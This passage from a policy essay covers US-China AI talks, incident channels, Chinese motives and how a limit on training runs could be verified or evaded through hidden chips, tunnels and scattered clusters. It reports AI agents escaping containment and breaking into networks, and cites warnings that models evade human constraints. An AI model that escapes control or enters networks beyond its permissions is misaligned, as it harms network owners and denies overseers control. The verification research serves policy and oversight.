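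According to RAND, American policymakers decided against sharing the technology with Pakistan because they feared that Pakistan would keep its weapons readier to fire if it had better control over them. RAND also thinks that a lack of earlier contact between experts hindered cooperation with both Pakistan and China, whereas American and Soviet experts had dealt with each other before. That is a reason to start talks on AI before there is anything urgent to share. American and Chinese experts still met outside Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, although official engagement on the subject had broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit.

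The comparison with AI has an important weakness, because many techniques that make AI safer also make it more useful, while a lock on a bomb doesn't make the bomb more powerful.

### Does safety knowledge also improve capability?

RAND describes three ways in which safety research shared with a rival can also serve other purposes. First, some techniques do so directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that score better. That can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to follow instructions well or to repeat Communist Party ideology. Second, developers can repurpose some safety tools, for example by training a model on a test that was meant to measure its hacking skills. Third, research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would be especially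 valuable to Chinese companies that are short of chips.

Safer technology can also encourage people to take more risks. RAND compares this to a driver who goes faster after getting better seatbelts and brakes. If Chinese commanders trusted an AI more, they might put it into weapons sooner, while it was still unreliable.

One reply is that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, so withholding them only delays China. RAND accepts this but thinks even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It recommends sticking to less technical subjects, such as incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous.

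The objection is strongest for loss of control, because methods that make a model do what its developers want are valuable commercially and militarily. It also applies to detailed tests of models' hacking and biological skills. It is much weaker against rules for screening DNA orders, which contain nothing that would improve a model. It hardly applies to nuclear command or accident warnings, because a promise to leave nuclear decisions to people gives away no technology, and a warning that an agent has escaped can leave out how the agent works.

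### Would good domestic rules be enough?

Some people think that each country could deal with most of the danger by regulating its own companies. Max Tegmark expects governments to do so out of self-interest. The OpenAI incidents partly support this view, since better containment at one American company could have prevented both without any foreign government's agreement. The Singapore consensus also argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers lacked incentives to use them.

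China has tightened its rules on a dangerous technology before. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had secretly edited the genes of newborn twins. Knight and Singer recall that China first celebrated the work, then punished him after an international outcry and outlawed unauthorised editing of genes that parents pass on to their children. No treaty required this. But China gave up no military advantage by banning gene-edited babies, so the case is weak evidence of whether it would restrain its best AI laboratories.

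Domestic rules could remove most of the danger and still leave a good reason to cooperate. Suppose, for illustration, American developers account for 80 percent of some AI risk and good American rules remove nine-tenths of their share. The total risk would fall by 72 percent, and 20 of the remaining 28 percentage points would come from abroad. Better American rules would leave a larger share of the remaining risk dependent on other governments.

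Domestic rules are more effective against some AI dangers than others. They help most against cyberattacks, because a country can repair its own software. They also help a great deal against loss of control while most of the leading laboratories are American, but will help less as Chinese laboratories catch up. They are less effective against biological weapons, since one carelessly released model can undo the precautions of every other developer. In nuclear command, American rules can prevent American mistakes but not Chinese ones. In a crisis, even excellent American rules would not help a president determine whether an intrusion from China was an accident.

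## What does China want from talks, and what have they achieved?

If a Chinese company's AI agent accidentally broke into an American military network, only China could give a quick and credible explanation. Whether it would depends partly on what its government wants from talks. Beijing says it wants to manage shared dangers, give the United Nations the main role in governing AI, and end barriers to technology. By early December 2026, two and a half years of on-and-off official contact had produced a joint statement on nuclear weapons, an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents, and an understanding, described by Scott Bessent on American television, about military decisions.

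### What Beijing asks for

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a non-binding document it published in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Most of the plan's 13 points concern development, such as building data centres, sharing open-source models and helping poorer countries acquire the technology. One point deals directly with safety, and it calls on countries to test for risks, exchange information about threats and prepare for emergencies.

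At the same conference, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted the idea that autumn at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. At the 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). An organisation of such countries could help its members obtain models and train engineers without American support, but it could not restrain the leading laboratories, most of which are American. Trump also opposes any global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

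Beijing also wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. In September 2026 a reporter asked whether the new dialogue with Washington meant that policy had changed. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, repeated that the UN should come first and said China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

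Beijing most wants to avoid coalitions like the one Amodei proposes. When a journalist asked on 16 November about the San Francisco Declaration, signed the day before, Guo's colleague Mao Ning answered that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service).

Xi made a similar request at the White House on 24 September. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”* (2026), he said that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other, that people must keep control of AI, and that both governments should prevent its misuse. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, was more explicit. It welcomed the dialogue as a way to prevent malicious uses of AI, and argued that barriers to technology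 and trade raise the cost of innovation and leave less room for the two countries to cooperate.

Beijing presents American chip controls as part of the problem that talks should solve, while Washington treats them as a separate matter. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion when Bessent proposed an AI alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September.

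### Is China really worried?

The best recent evidence that it is comes from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal. In November 2026 it published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to a LessWrong post, *Trump on superintelligence*.

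Qiushi's readers are mainly party officials, so its essay is unlikely to be propaganda meant for Americans. But the essay is about global governance, and warning of AI's dangers also helps Beijing argue for the international bodies it favours. Publishing an essay also requires much less sacrifice than imposing a rule that slows down a Chinese laboratory.

Xiao Qian, who helps to run a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, sees a consensus on safety forming in Chinese companies too. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, a translation of her Foreign Policy article, Xiao (2026) notes that Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently talked in public about artificial general intelligence and stressed safety evaluation and responsible deployment. Their words are some evidence of a change in attitude, though Z.ai's GLM-5.3 suggests that the company's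 safeguards have not kept up.

Chinese state media also find the dangers of AI a convenient subject. CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the text of a programme on the state broadcaster, describes the OpenAI break-ins in Australia and at Hugging Face and a near miss at sea involving the American military. An audience could conclude from it that AI is dangerous and that Americans are careless, but the criticism of Americans does not make the warning about AI insincere.

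### Does it want to slow the leader down?

Some Americans suspect that Beijing talks about safety to hold back the country leading in AI. Trump called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) recounts that Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give the United States the advantage. Each side suspected that the same warnings were the other's trick, as usually happens in a security dilemma.

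China's reaction counts somewhat against the suspicion that it mainly wants to slow the United States. If it did, it should have been pleased when Amodei, the head of a leading American laboratory, called for slower progress. But Amodei also wants to keep China short of chips, so his plan would have left China in second place. Beijing could reject the plan for that reason and still hope for a slowdown on better terms.

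There is stronger evidence that China wants time to catch up. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Xi had used the May summit to extend the trade-war truce, gain "time and strategic space", and forestall new tariffs and export controls. China benefits even if the Americans keep training models, as long as the talks make Washington reluctant to add restrictions.

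According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators held the reverse theory, that the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls whatever happened, and thought this would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If Chinese leaders agree, they probably don't expect the talks to get them many chips.

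### Does it want to write the rules?

This reading has the most support in China's own documents. The Action Plan, the proposed organisation and the emphasis on the UN would all move decisions about AI to forums where China has many supporters and the United States can be outvoted. China's partnerships with developing countries serve the same goal, and those countries have their own reasons to want a say in AI decisions.

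Beijing also seems to want recognition as America's equal. Diao Daming, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, said that talks between the two countries would give global AI governance "twin-engine" leadership, according to the state broadcaster CRI News Radio's *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* (2026). Joint leadership by two countries is hard to reconcile with a system in which the UN leads and every country has a say, and a country such as Kenya might see it as rule by two powers.

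The diplomatic language has also changed slightly. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said relations should rest on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese text in September added "respect" before those words. Diao explained that respect means accepting each other's social system, path of development and core interests. A strategy that seeks democratic preeminence because of how China governs itself does not show respect in this sense.

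These motives can coexist, and officials in different ministries may weigh them differently. For some agreements, it hardly matters which is strongest. Even if China cared only about status, it would have reason to tell Washington that an escaped AI agent was not an attack, because it would suffer in a war if Washington mistook it for one. Motive matters far more for a limit on training, because a government that was only buying time would break the limit once it had caught up.

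### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Some Chinese companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something beyond it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek has described AGI as its aim since it was founded in 2023.

The government's published plans focus more on putting AI to use. The AI+ initiative of August 2025 aims for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but it has no comparable target for superintelligence. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua, devotes a chapter to the different paths that China and the United States are taking towards general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues, writing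 in the West, also doubt that Beijing has decided to race.

The public evidence suggests that China's companies are ambitious, while its government cares most about putting AI to use. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a government that had secretly decided to race would publish much the same plans. China's chip shortage also makes it hard to tell whether it isn't racing or is racing with too little compute.

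The Qiushi essay shows that ideas about an intelligence explosion, once confined to specialists, have reached the party's official journal. Officials who believe in such an explosion may want to prevent it, but Aschenbrenner would expect them to conclude that China should reach it first.

### Geneva and Lima

The first official talks came out of a meeting between Xi and President Joe Biden near San Francisco in November 2023. On 14 May 2024, delegations met in Geneva and discussed the risks of AI and its global governance. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

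Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, says the Geneva meeting made AI a standing item in dialogue between the two governments. That is generous, because Xiao notes that the two governments held no formal talks on AI for the next two years. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that the Geneva meeting stalled, and they want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts. They would also keep export controls off the agenda and have the two sides exchange good practice rather than negotiate anything like an arms-control deal.

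Unofficial contact continued through Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution in Washington, which have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and security since October 2019. The participants have published glossaries to make sure they use terms in the same way. In 2024 the Chinese and US governments also supported each other's UN resolutions on AI.

When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. CCTV News gives the same account, so Beijing confirms the commitment. The commitment does not ban AI from nuclear command systems, although Bucknall and colleagues describe it as doing so.

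The Lima statement is not a treaty, and neither government can inspect the other to check that it is complying. It also committed the United States to nothing new, because its published nuclear policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. But the United States, Britain and France had already made such a pledge and had been urging China and Russia to do the same. In Lima, China did so jointly with the United States for the first time.

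### The military AI summits

A wider group of countries has discussed military AI at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit ended with a non-binding document that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed its document | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
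| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 on Spain's published list | No | No |

The documents became more specific as the two leading powers dropped out. In The Hague, governments endorsed a short call to use military AI responsibly. The "blueprint for action" in Seoul went further by including human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China sent a representative but did not endorse it. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted much the same principle. So China must have objected to something else, perhaps other parts of the blueprint or accepting rules that American allies had drafted. China apparently found it easier to accept an agreement between two equals, which also brings prestige.

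### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi restarted official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry said they had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, says the summit made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum at Stanford University, specialists were less sure what the new channels would deliver.

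The dialogue first met four months later in New York, as part of a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced this on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same officials therefore discussed both tariffs and how to prevent AI accidents. One advantage was that Bessent has direct access to Trump and could get an agreement in time for Xi's visit. But tariff negotiators are unlikely to know how to test a model for hacking skills, and AI talks tied to trade talks could suffer when the trade talks go badly.

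Xi arrived in Washington three days after Bessent made his proposal, and both governments published the results at the end of the visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* includes wording from both the White House and China's State Council. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the full Chinese list.

| Subject | White House | State Council |
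|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agree on establishing them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one | Both agree to establish one |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Not on the list |

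Most of these differences are harmless. For example, a meeting in October would have satisfied the White House's text but not the State Council's, and nobody is likely to quarrel over that. The last row is more revealing, because the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese government went on calling it AI. Trump may have mistaken politeness for consent, or Xi may have agreed and his officials ignored it. Either way, it was unwise to assume that the Chinese government had accepted something because the White House said so.

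The two texts describe the incident channel in almost the same words, and both are vague. As Berkowitz pointed out at the time, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued its new working groups because these could stop disputes from escalating.

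### Did the dialogue meet in November?

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. She did not name the department, but the commerce ministry is the most likely candidate because it had announced the first session.

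Bessent gave a fuller account on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance this work, and added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

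It is unclear whether the promised session happened. Bessent listed the results of Shenzhen in a television interview on 20 November, and AsiaOne's report of the interview mentions the leaders' understanding on military AI but no meeting of the dialogue. Officials may have met without publicity or treated the leaders' conversation as the November exchange. Either way, the dialogue should be judged by whether it produces something laboratories can use, such as a common way to test a model for dangerous skills, and neither government has announced anything like that.

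### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent described the understanding in three ways during the same interview, and they differ in scope. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Then he said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Finally he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

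Suppose an officer orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The first version would forbid this unless someone approved each target, while the last would allow it because a person launched the operation. The last version would also allow a drone to fire on its own in a small skirmish that nobody considered a major operation.

Both countries' existing policies leave similar room for interpretation. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve every shot. China has also called for human control of weapons, but it has defined the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable so narrowly that a weapon with an off switch would not count. If the Shenzhen understanding has the narrowest of Bessent's meanings, neither army may have to change anything.

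The CCTV programme discussed an incident that CNN first reported on 19 September. An American crew on patrol on the high seas prepared to stop and board a merchant ship after receiving intelligence that it was carrying nuclear material. At the last moment, an officer checked the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. The officer prevented a mistaken boarding, but the analyst had passed on the chatbot's error, which suggests that human involvement can stop such mistakes but does not guarantee it. A rule that merely requires a person to be involved would have been satisfied even if the boarding had gone ahead.

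It is unclear whether the understanding exists in writing, or whether Beijing would describe it as Bessent did. It is consistent with what Xi said in September about human control, so there is no particular reason to think that Bessent invented it. But the White House had also announced an agreement on "super intelligence", and the Chinese government kept its old term. Udinmwen attributes the new understanding to the American government. The Lima statement covers fewer weapons but is worth more as a commitment, because both governments have stated it in nearly the same words.

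Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A joint text specifying which decisions need a person, and what that person has to do, would settle most of these doubts even if neither side could check the other's compliance.

### Who would answer a warning?

The incident channel may already be operating. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV in a programme published on 5 October that he understood the channel had begun to operate. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that six weeks later the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Bessent has said only that each side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models.

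People on both sides compare the channel to the "red telephone" between Moscow and Washington. Chris Lehane, who runs global policy at OpenAI, told CCTV that his company had discussed something practical and basic along those lines. Despite its name, the original sent encrypted text, which leaves less room for mistranslation than speech and gives leaders time to think. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages took almost 12 hours to reach Washington and be decoded. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build the link in June 1963, and it opened that August.

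Much of the Washington-Moscow hotline's value lay in its practical details. The 1963 memorandum specified the cable route and equipment, and required each government to keep the line open and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested the link every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Soviet and American leaders used it to explain their intentions, including those behind the movements of American ships and aircraft in the Mediterranean. The AI channel has the same broad purpose, but neither Washington nor Beijing has published any such details about it.

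China and the United States have had a military telephone link since 2008, but China has cut off or refused contact when tensions were high. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere. In 2001, before the link existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane near the island of Hainan, and the American ambassador spent hours trying to find a senior official who would take his calls.

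Chinese officials see American patrols near their coast as the real danger and worry that a reliable hotline would make the Americans feel safer running those patrols. Leaving calls unanswered is a way to express displeasure and keep the Americans cautious. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to say anything before the party leadership has decided on its position. An AI channel run by the same people under the same rules would probably fail in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would be needed most.

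A defence secretary who phones his counterpart wants answers, whereas a government reporting an accident with its own AI mostly needs someone to read the message. The incident channel therefore has less to fear from the other side not answering than from a government not sending a report. A government with an accident to report will be embarrassed, its company may not have told it the whole story, and it may hope to fix the problem before anyone notices. OpenAI, for example, took 83 days to tell an allied government about a breach that did little damage.

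In 1971, eight years after the Cold War hotline opened, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement gave the hotline a stated threshold and a duty to report, which the AI channel lacks. An equivalent for AI might require a warning within hours whenever a company or army loses control of an agent that has entered another country's networks, even if nobody yet knows what it did there.

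## Could an AI arms-control agreement be verified?

A government loses little by keeping a promise to report accidents with its AI. But if it keeps a promise to train smaller models, it could lose its lead to a rival that secretly breaks the same promise. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might continue, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026).

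Research on verification partly supports his worry. Inspectors could probably find very large training runs, but smaller ones are much easier to hide, and nobody has yet built most of the equipment that would show what known chips are being used for.

### Why is arms control so rare?

Arms-control agreements could spare both sides the harms of the security dilemma, yet Coe and Vaynman (2019) note in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states hardly ever make them. This is usually attributed to each state's fear that the other will cheat in secret. States could remove that fear by letting their rivals inspect everything, but Coe and Vaynman argue that they refuse because inspectors learn more than they came to check. An inspector who searches a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to expose cheating, but not so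 much that it reveals weaknesses.

Their model shows how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose a secret weapons programme has a probability λ of succeeding in any one period, and the rival has a probability τ of detecting it if it hasn't yet succeeded. Let S be what the deal saves the two sides compared with having no deal, and G what the cheater gains if the programme succeeds. Leaving out the cost of the programme, cheating does not pay if

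[λ + (1 − λ)τ] × S ≥ λ × G.

The left side is the most the cheater can lose, multiplied by the chance that the deal collapses because the programme has succeeded or the rival has found it. If λ is 10 percent and success is worth five times S, the rival has to detect cheating at least 44 percent of the time in each period. If success is worth ten times S, the rival has to detect it every time, and if success is worth more than that, no monitoring is good enough. So the more decisive governments think a lead in AI would be, the harder it is to make any agreement hold. Aschenbrenner has so little faith in treaties because he thinks a lead of months could be decisive.

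Sometimes spying alone gives a high enough τ. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that spies could watch. They never limited aircraft or armies. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so a limit would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how poorly armed it was, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

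In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had a more personal reason to keep weapons inspectors out. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors needed access to his palaces, which were big enough to hide a weapons programme. But he lived there, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons he had in fact given up, and this misunderstanding contributed to the war of 2003. If China refused to open its data centres to inspectors, that would not prove it was cheating either.

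### A treaty with inspections and one without

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes design inspections both can accept. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of, so spying alone could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories.

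In the second round of talks, American negotiators suggested monitoring a single production plant with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), inspectors also used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans thought they would catch any that mattered.

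Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, which it said Russia had tested only after the inspections ended. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has never had inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of workers. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Moscow admitted to the programme only in 1992, after a senior scientist defected. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that inspectors would expose commercial and biodefence secrets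 without catching determined cheats.

### Is AI more like missiles or microbes?

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) sorts 24 technologies by whether an outsider can tell their military uses from their civilian ones, and by whether they are confined to a few tasks or used throughout armies and businesses. Checking a limit takes closer inspection when the military and civilian versions look alike, and that inspection exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

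| | Confined to a few tasks | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Warships, artillery: agreements with little or no inspection |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear materials: agreements with close inspection | Cyberweapons, satellites, modern drones: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in what they call the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal too much. A targeting system and a delivery company's route planner may differ only in their code, and a government that opened its code to a rival could expose much of its army and economy. In 1984 the Reagan administration rejected a ban on anti-satellite weapons for similar reasons, saying that nobody could verify the ban without inspections and that inspecting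 satellites would disclose too much.

A cap on the computing power used in any one training run could avoid part of this problem. It would apply to banks and armies alike, so inspectors would not have to know what a model was for. Advanced AI chips are also much rarer than software, so checking a limit on training would be more like checking nuclear materials, which inspectors have done for decades, although the data centres would still contain many secrets.

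### How many chips does a training run need?

Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip would complete

10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

A run of 10^26 operations therefore needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. Breaking a limit ten times lower would take a tenth as many chips over the same 100 days.

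In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared draft agreements that would ban runs above thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. They also estimated how large a site must be for outsiders to find it. The table combines their estimates, including about one kilowatt of power per chip, with the calculation above.

| Size of run (operations) | Chips for 100 days | Power | Could outsiders find the site? |
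|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 290 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW | Usually, unless someone takes great care to hide it |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | Often not |
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.3 MW | Rarely, since it looks like any commercial building |

Better algorithms, like a lower limit, would require the parties to look for smaller sites. Each year, developers have needed about a third as many operations as the year before to reach a given level of ability. On that trend, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take 9,600 in a year, 3,200 in two years and about 1,100 in three. The site needed for that model is big enough for satellites to find today but would be hard to spot after about a year. To keep the same models out of reach, the parties would have to lower the limit by two-thirds every year.

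A cheater can also use fewer chips for longer. With 2,900 chips, a run of 10^26 operations takes 1,000 days. In an open race, the resulting model would be outdated by the time it was finished, but it might still be ahead if everyone else had stopped.

### Can inspectors track chips?

Advanced chip production is the easiest to monitor because few companies are involved. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work now and would keep working as the limit on training fell, because inspectors would track each chip individually. But China also makes AI chips, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories or stop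 production there.

Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owner, but its catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners but would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. Most of these are probably doing ordinary work for small companies, but a million chips would be enough for about 35 secret runs of 10^26 operations at once.

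Smuggled chips would add to that number. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in four months, and a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. These chips evaded export controls that the Chinese government had no wish to enforce. If China joined a treaty, it would have to declare them, but a government that meant to cheat would leave them out.

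### Can inspectors find a hidden data centre?

Satellites can find large data centres without the host country's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of rooftop units as a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

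Satellite images can also catch false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite pictures of one site in the United Arab Emirates and another in Memphis, Tennessee, and found that the two did not always match. But satellite images don't show what the chips inside a building are doing. Electricity records have the same weakness, because power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

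A state that wanted to hide chips could put them in a factory or a tunnel. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. The state could also divide the work among many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could host a cluster of 16 chips without attracting attention. If 130 of them did, fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would find at least one with 95 percent probability. At that rate, reaching the roughly 5,400 inspections implied by these figures would take about two years. Finding a single cluster could be enough to expose the network. But a government would have to let foreign inspectors into thousands of its factories and warehouses, which is close to the "anytime, anywhere" access that the superpowers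 rejected in the 1980s.

A secret training operation also depends on its staff keeping quiet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) calculates that a widely scattered operation would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and argues that no government could be sure they would all stay silent. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence.) The argument is weaker for an operation at one army base, which might need only a few hundred people with security clearances.

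### Can inspectors tell what known chips are doing?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check that a data centre which says it is answering customers' questions is not secretly training a new model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six methods, each of which should eventually work even if the others fail:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
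- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use, combined with rerunning some of the declared work to see whether it gives the same result
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

The methods that rely on people are ready now, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty. A determined state could probably get around the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. Baker and colleagues think they can see a plausible solution to every problem they found, which is encouraging, but the equipment they are judging mostly does not exist. Verification would also have to meet a high standard, since Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume a state might spend billions of dollars deceiving inspectors.

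An experiment from November 2026 shows both the promise and the difficulty of verification. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a clamp-on probe to record 23.4 hours of electric current in the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. He used the recordings of permitted work, such as answering prompts or sitting idle, to fit a program that flags anything unusual. Although the program was fitted without any examples of training, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training a model, even when he disguised the training in five different ways. On a separate day, he hid 188 short bursts of training among permitted work. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

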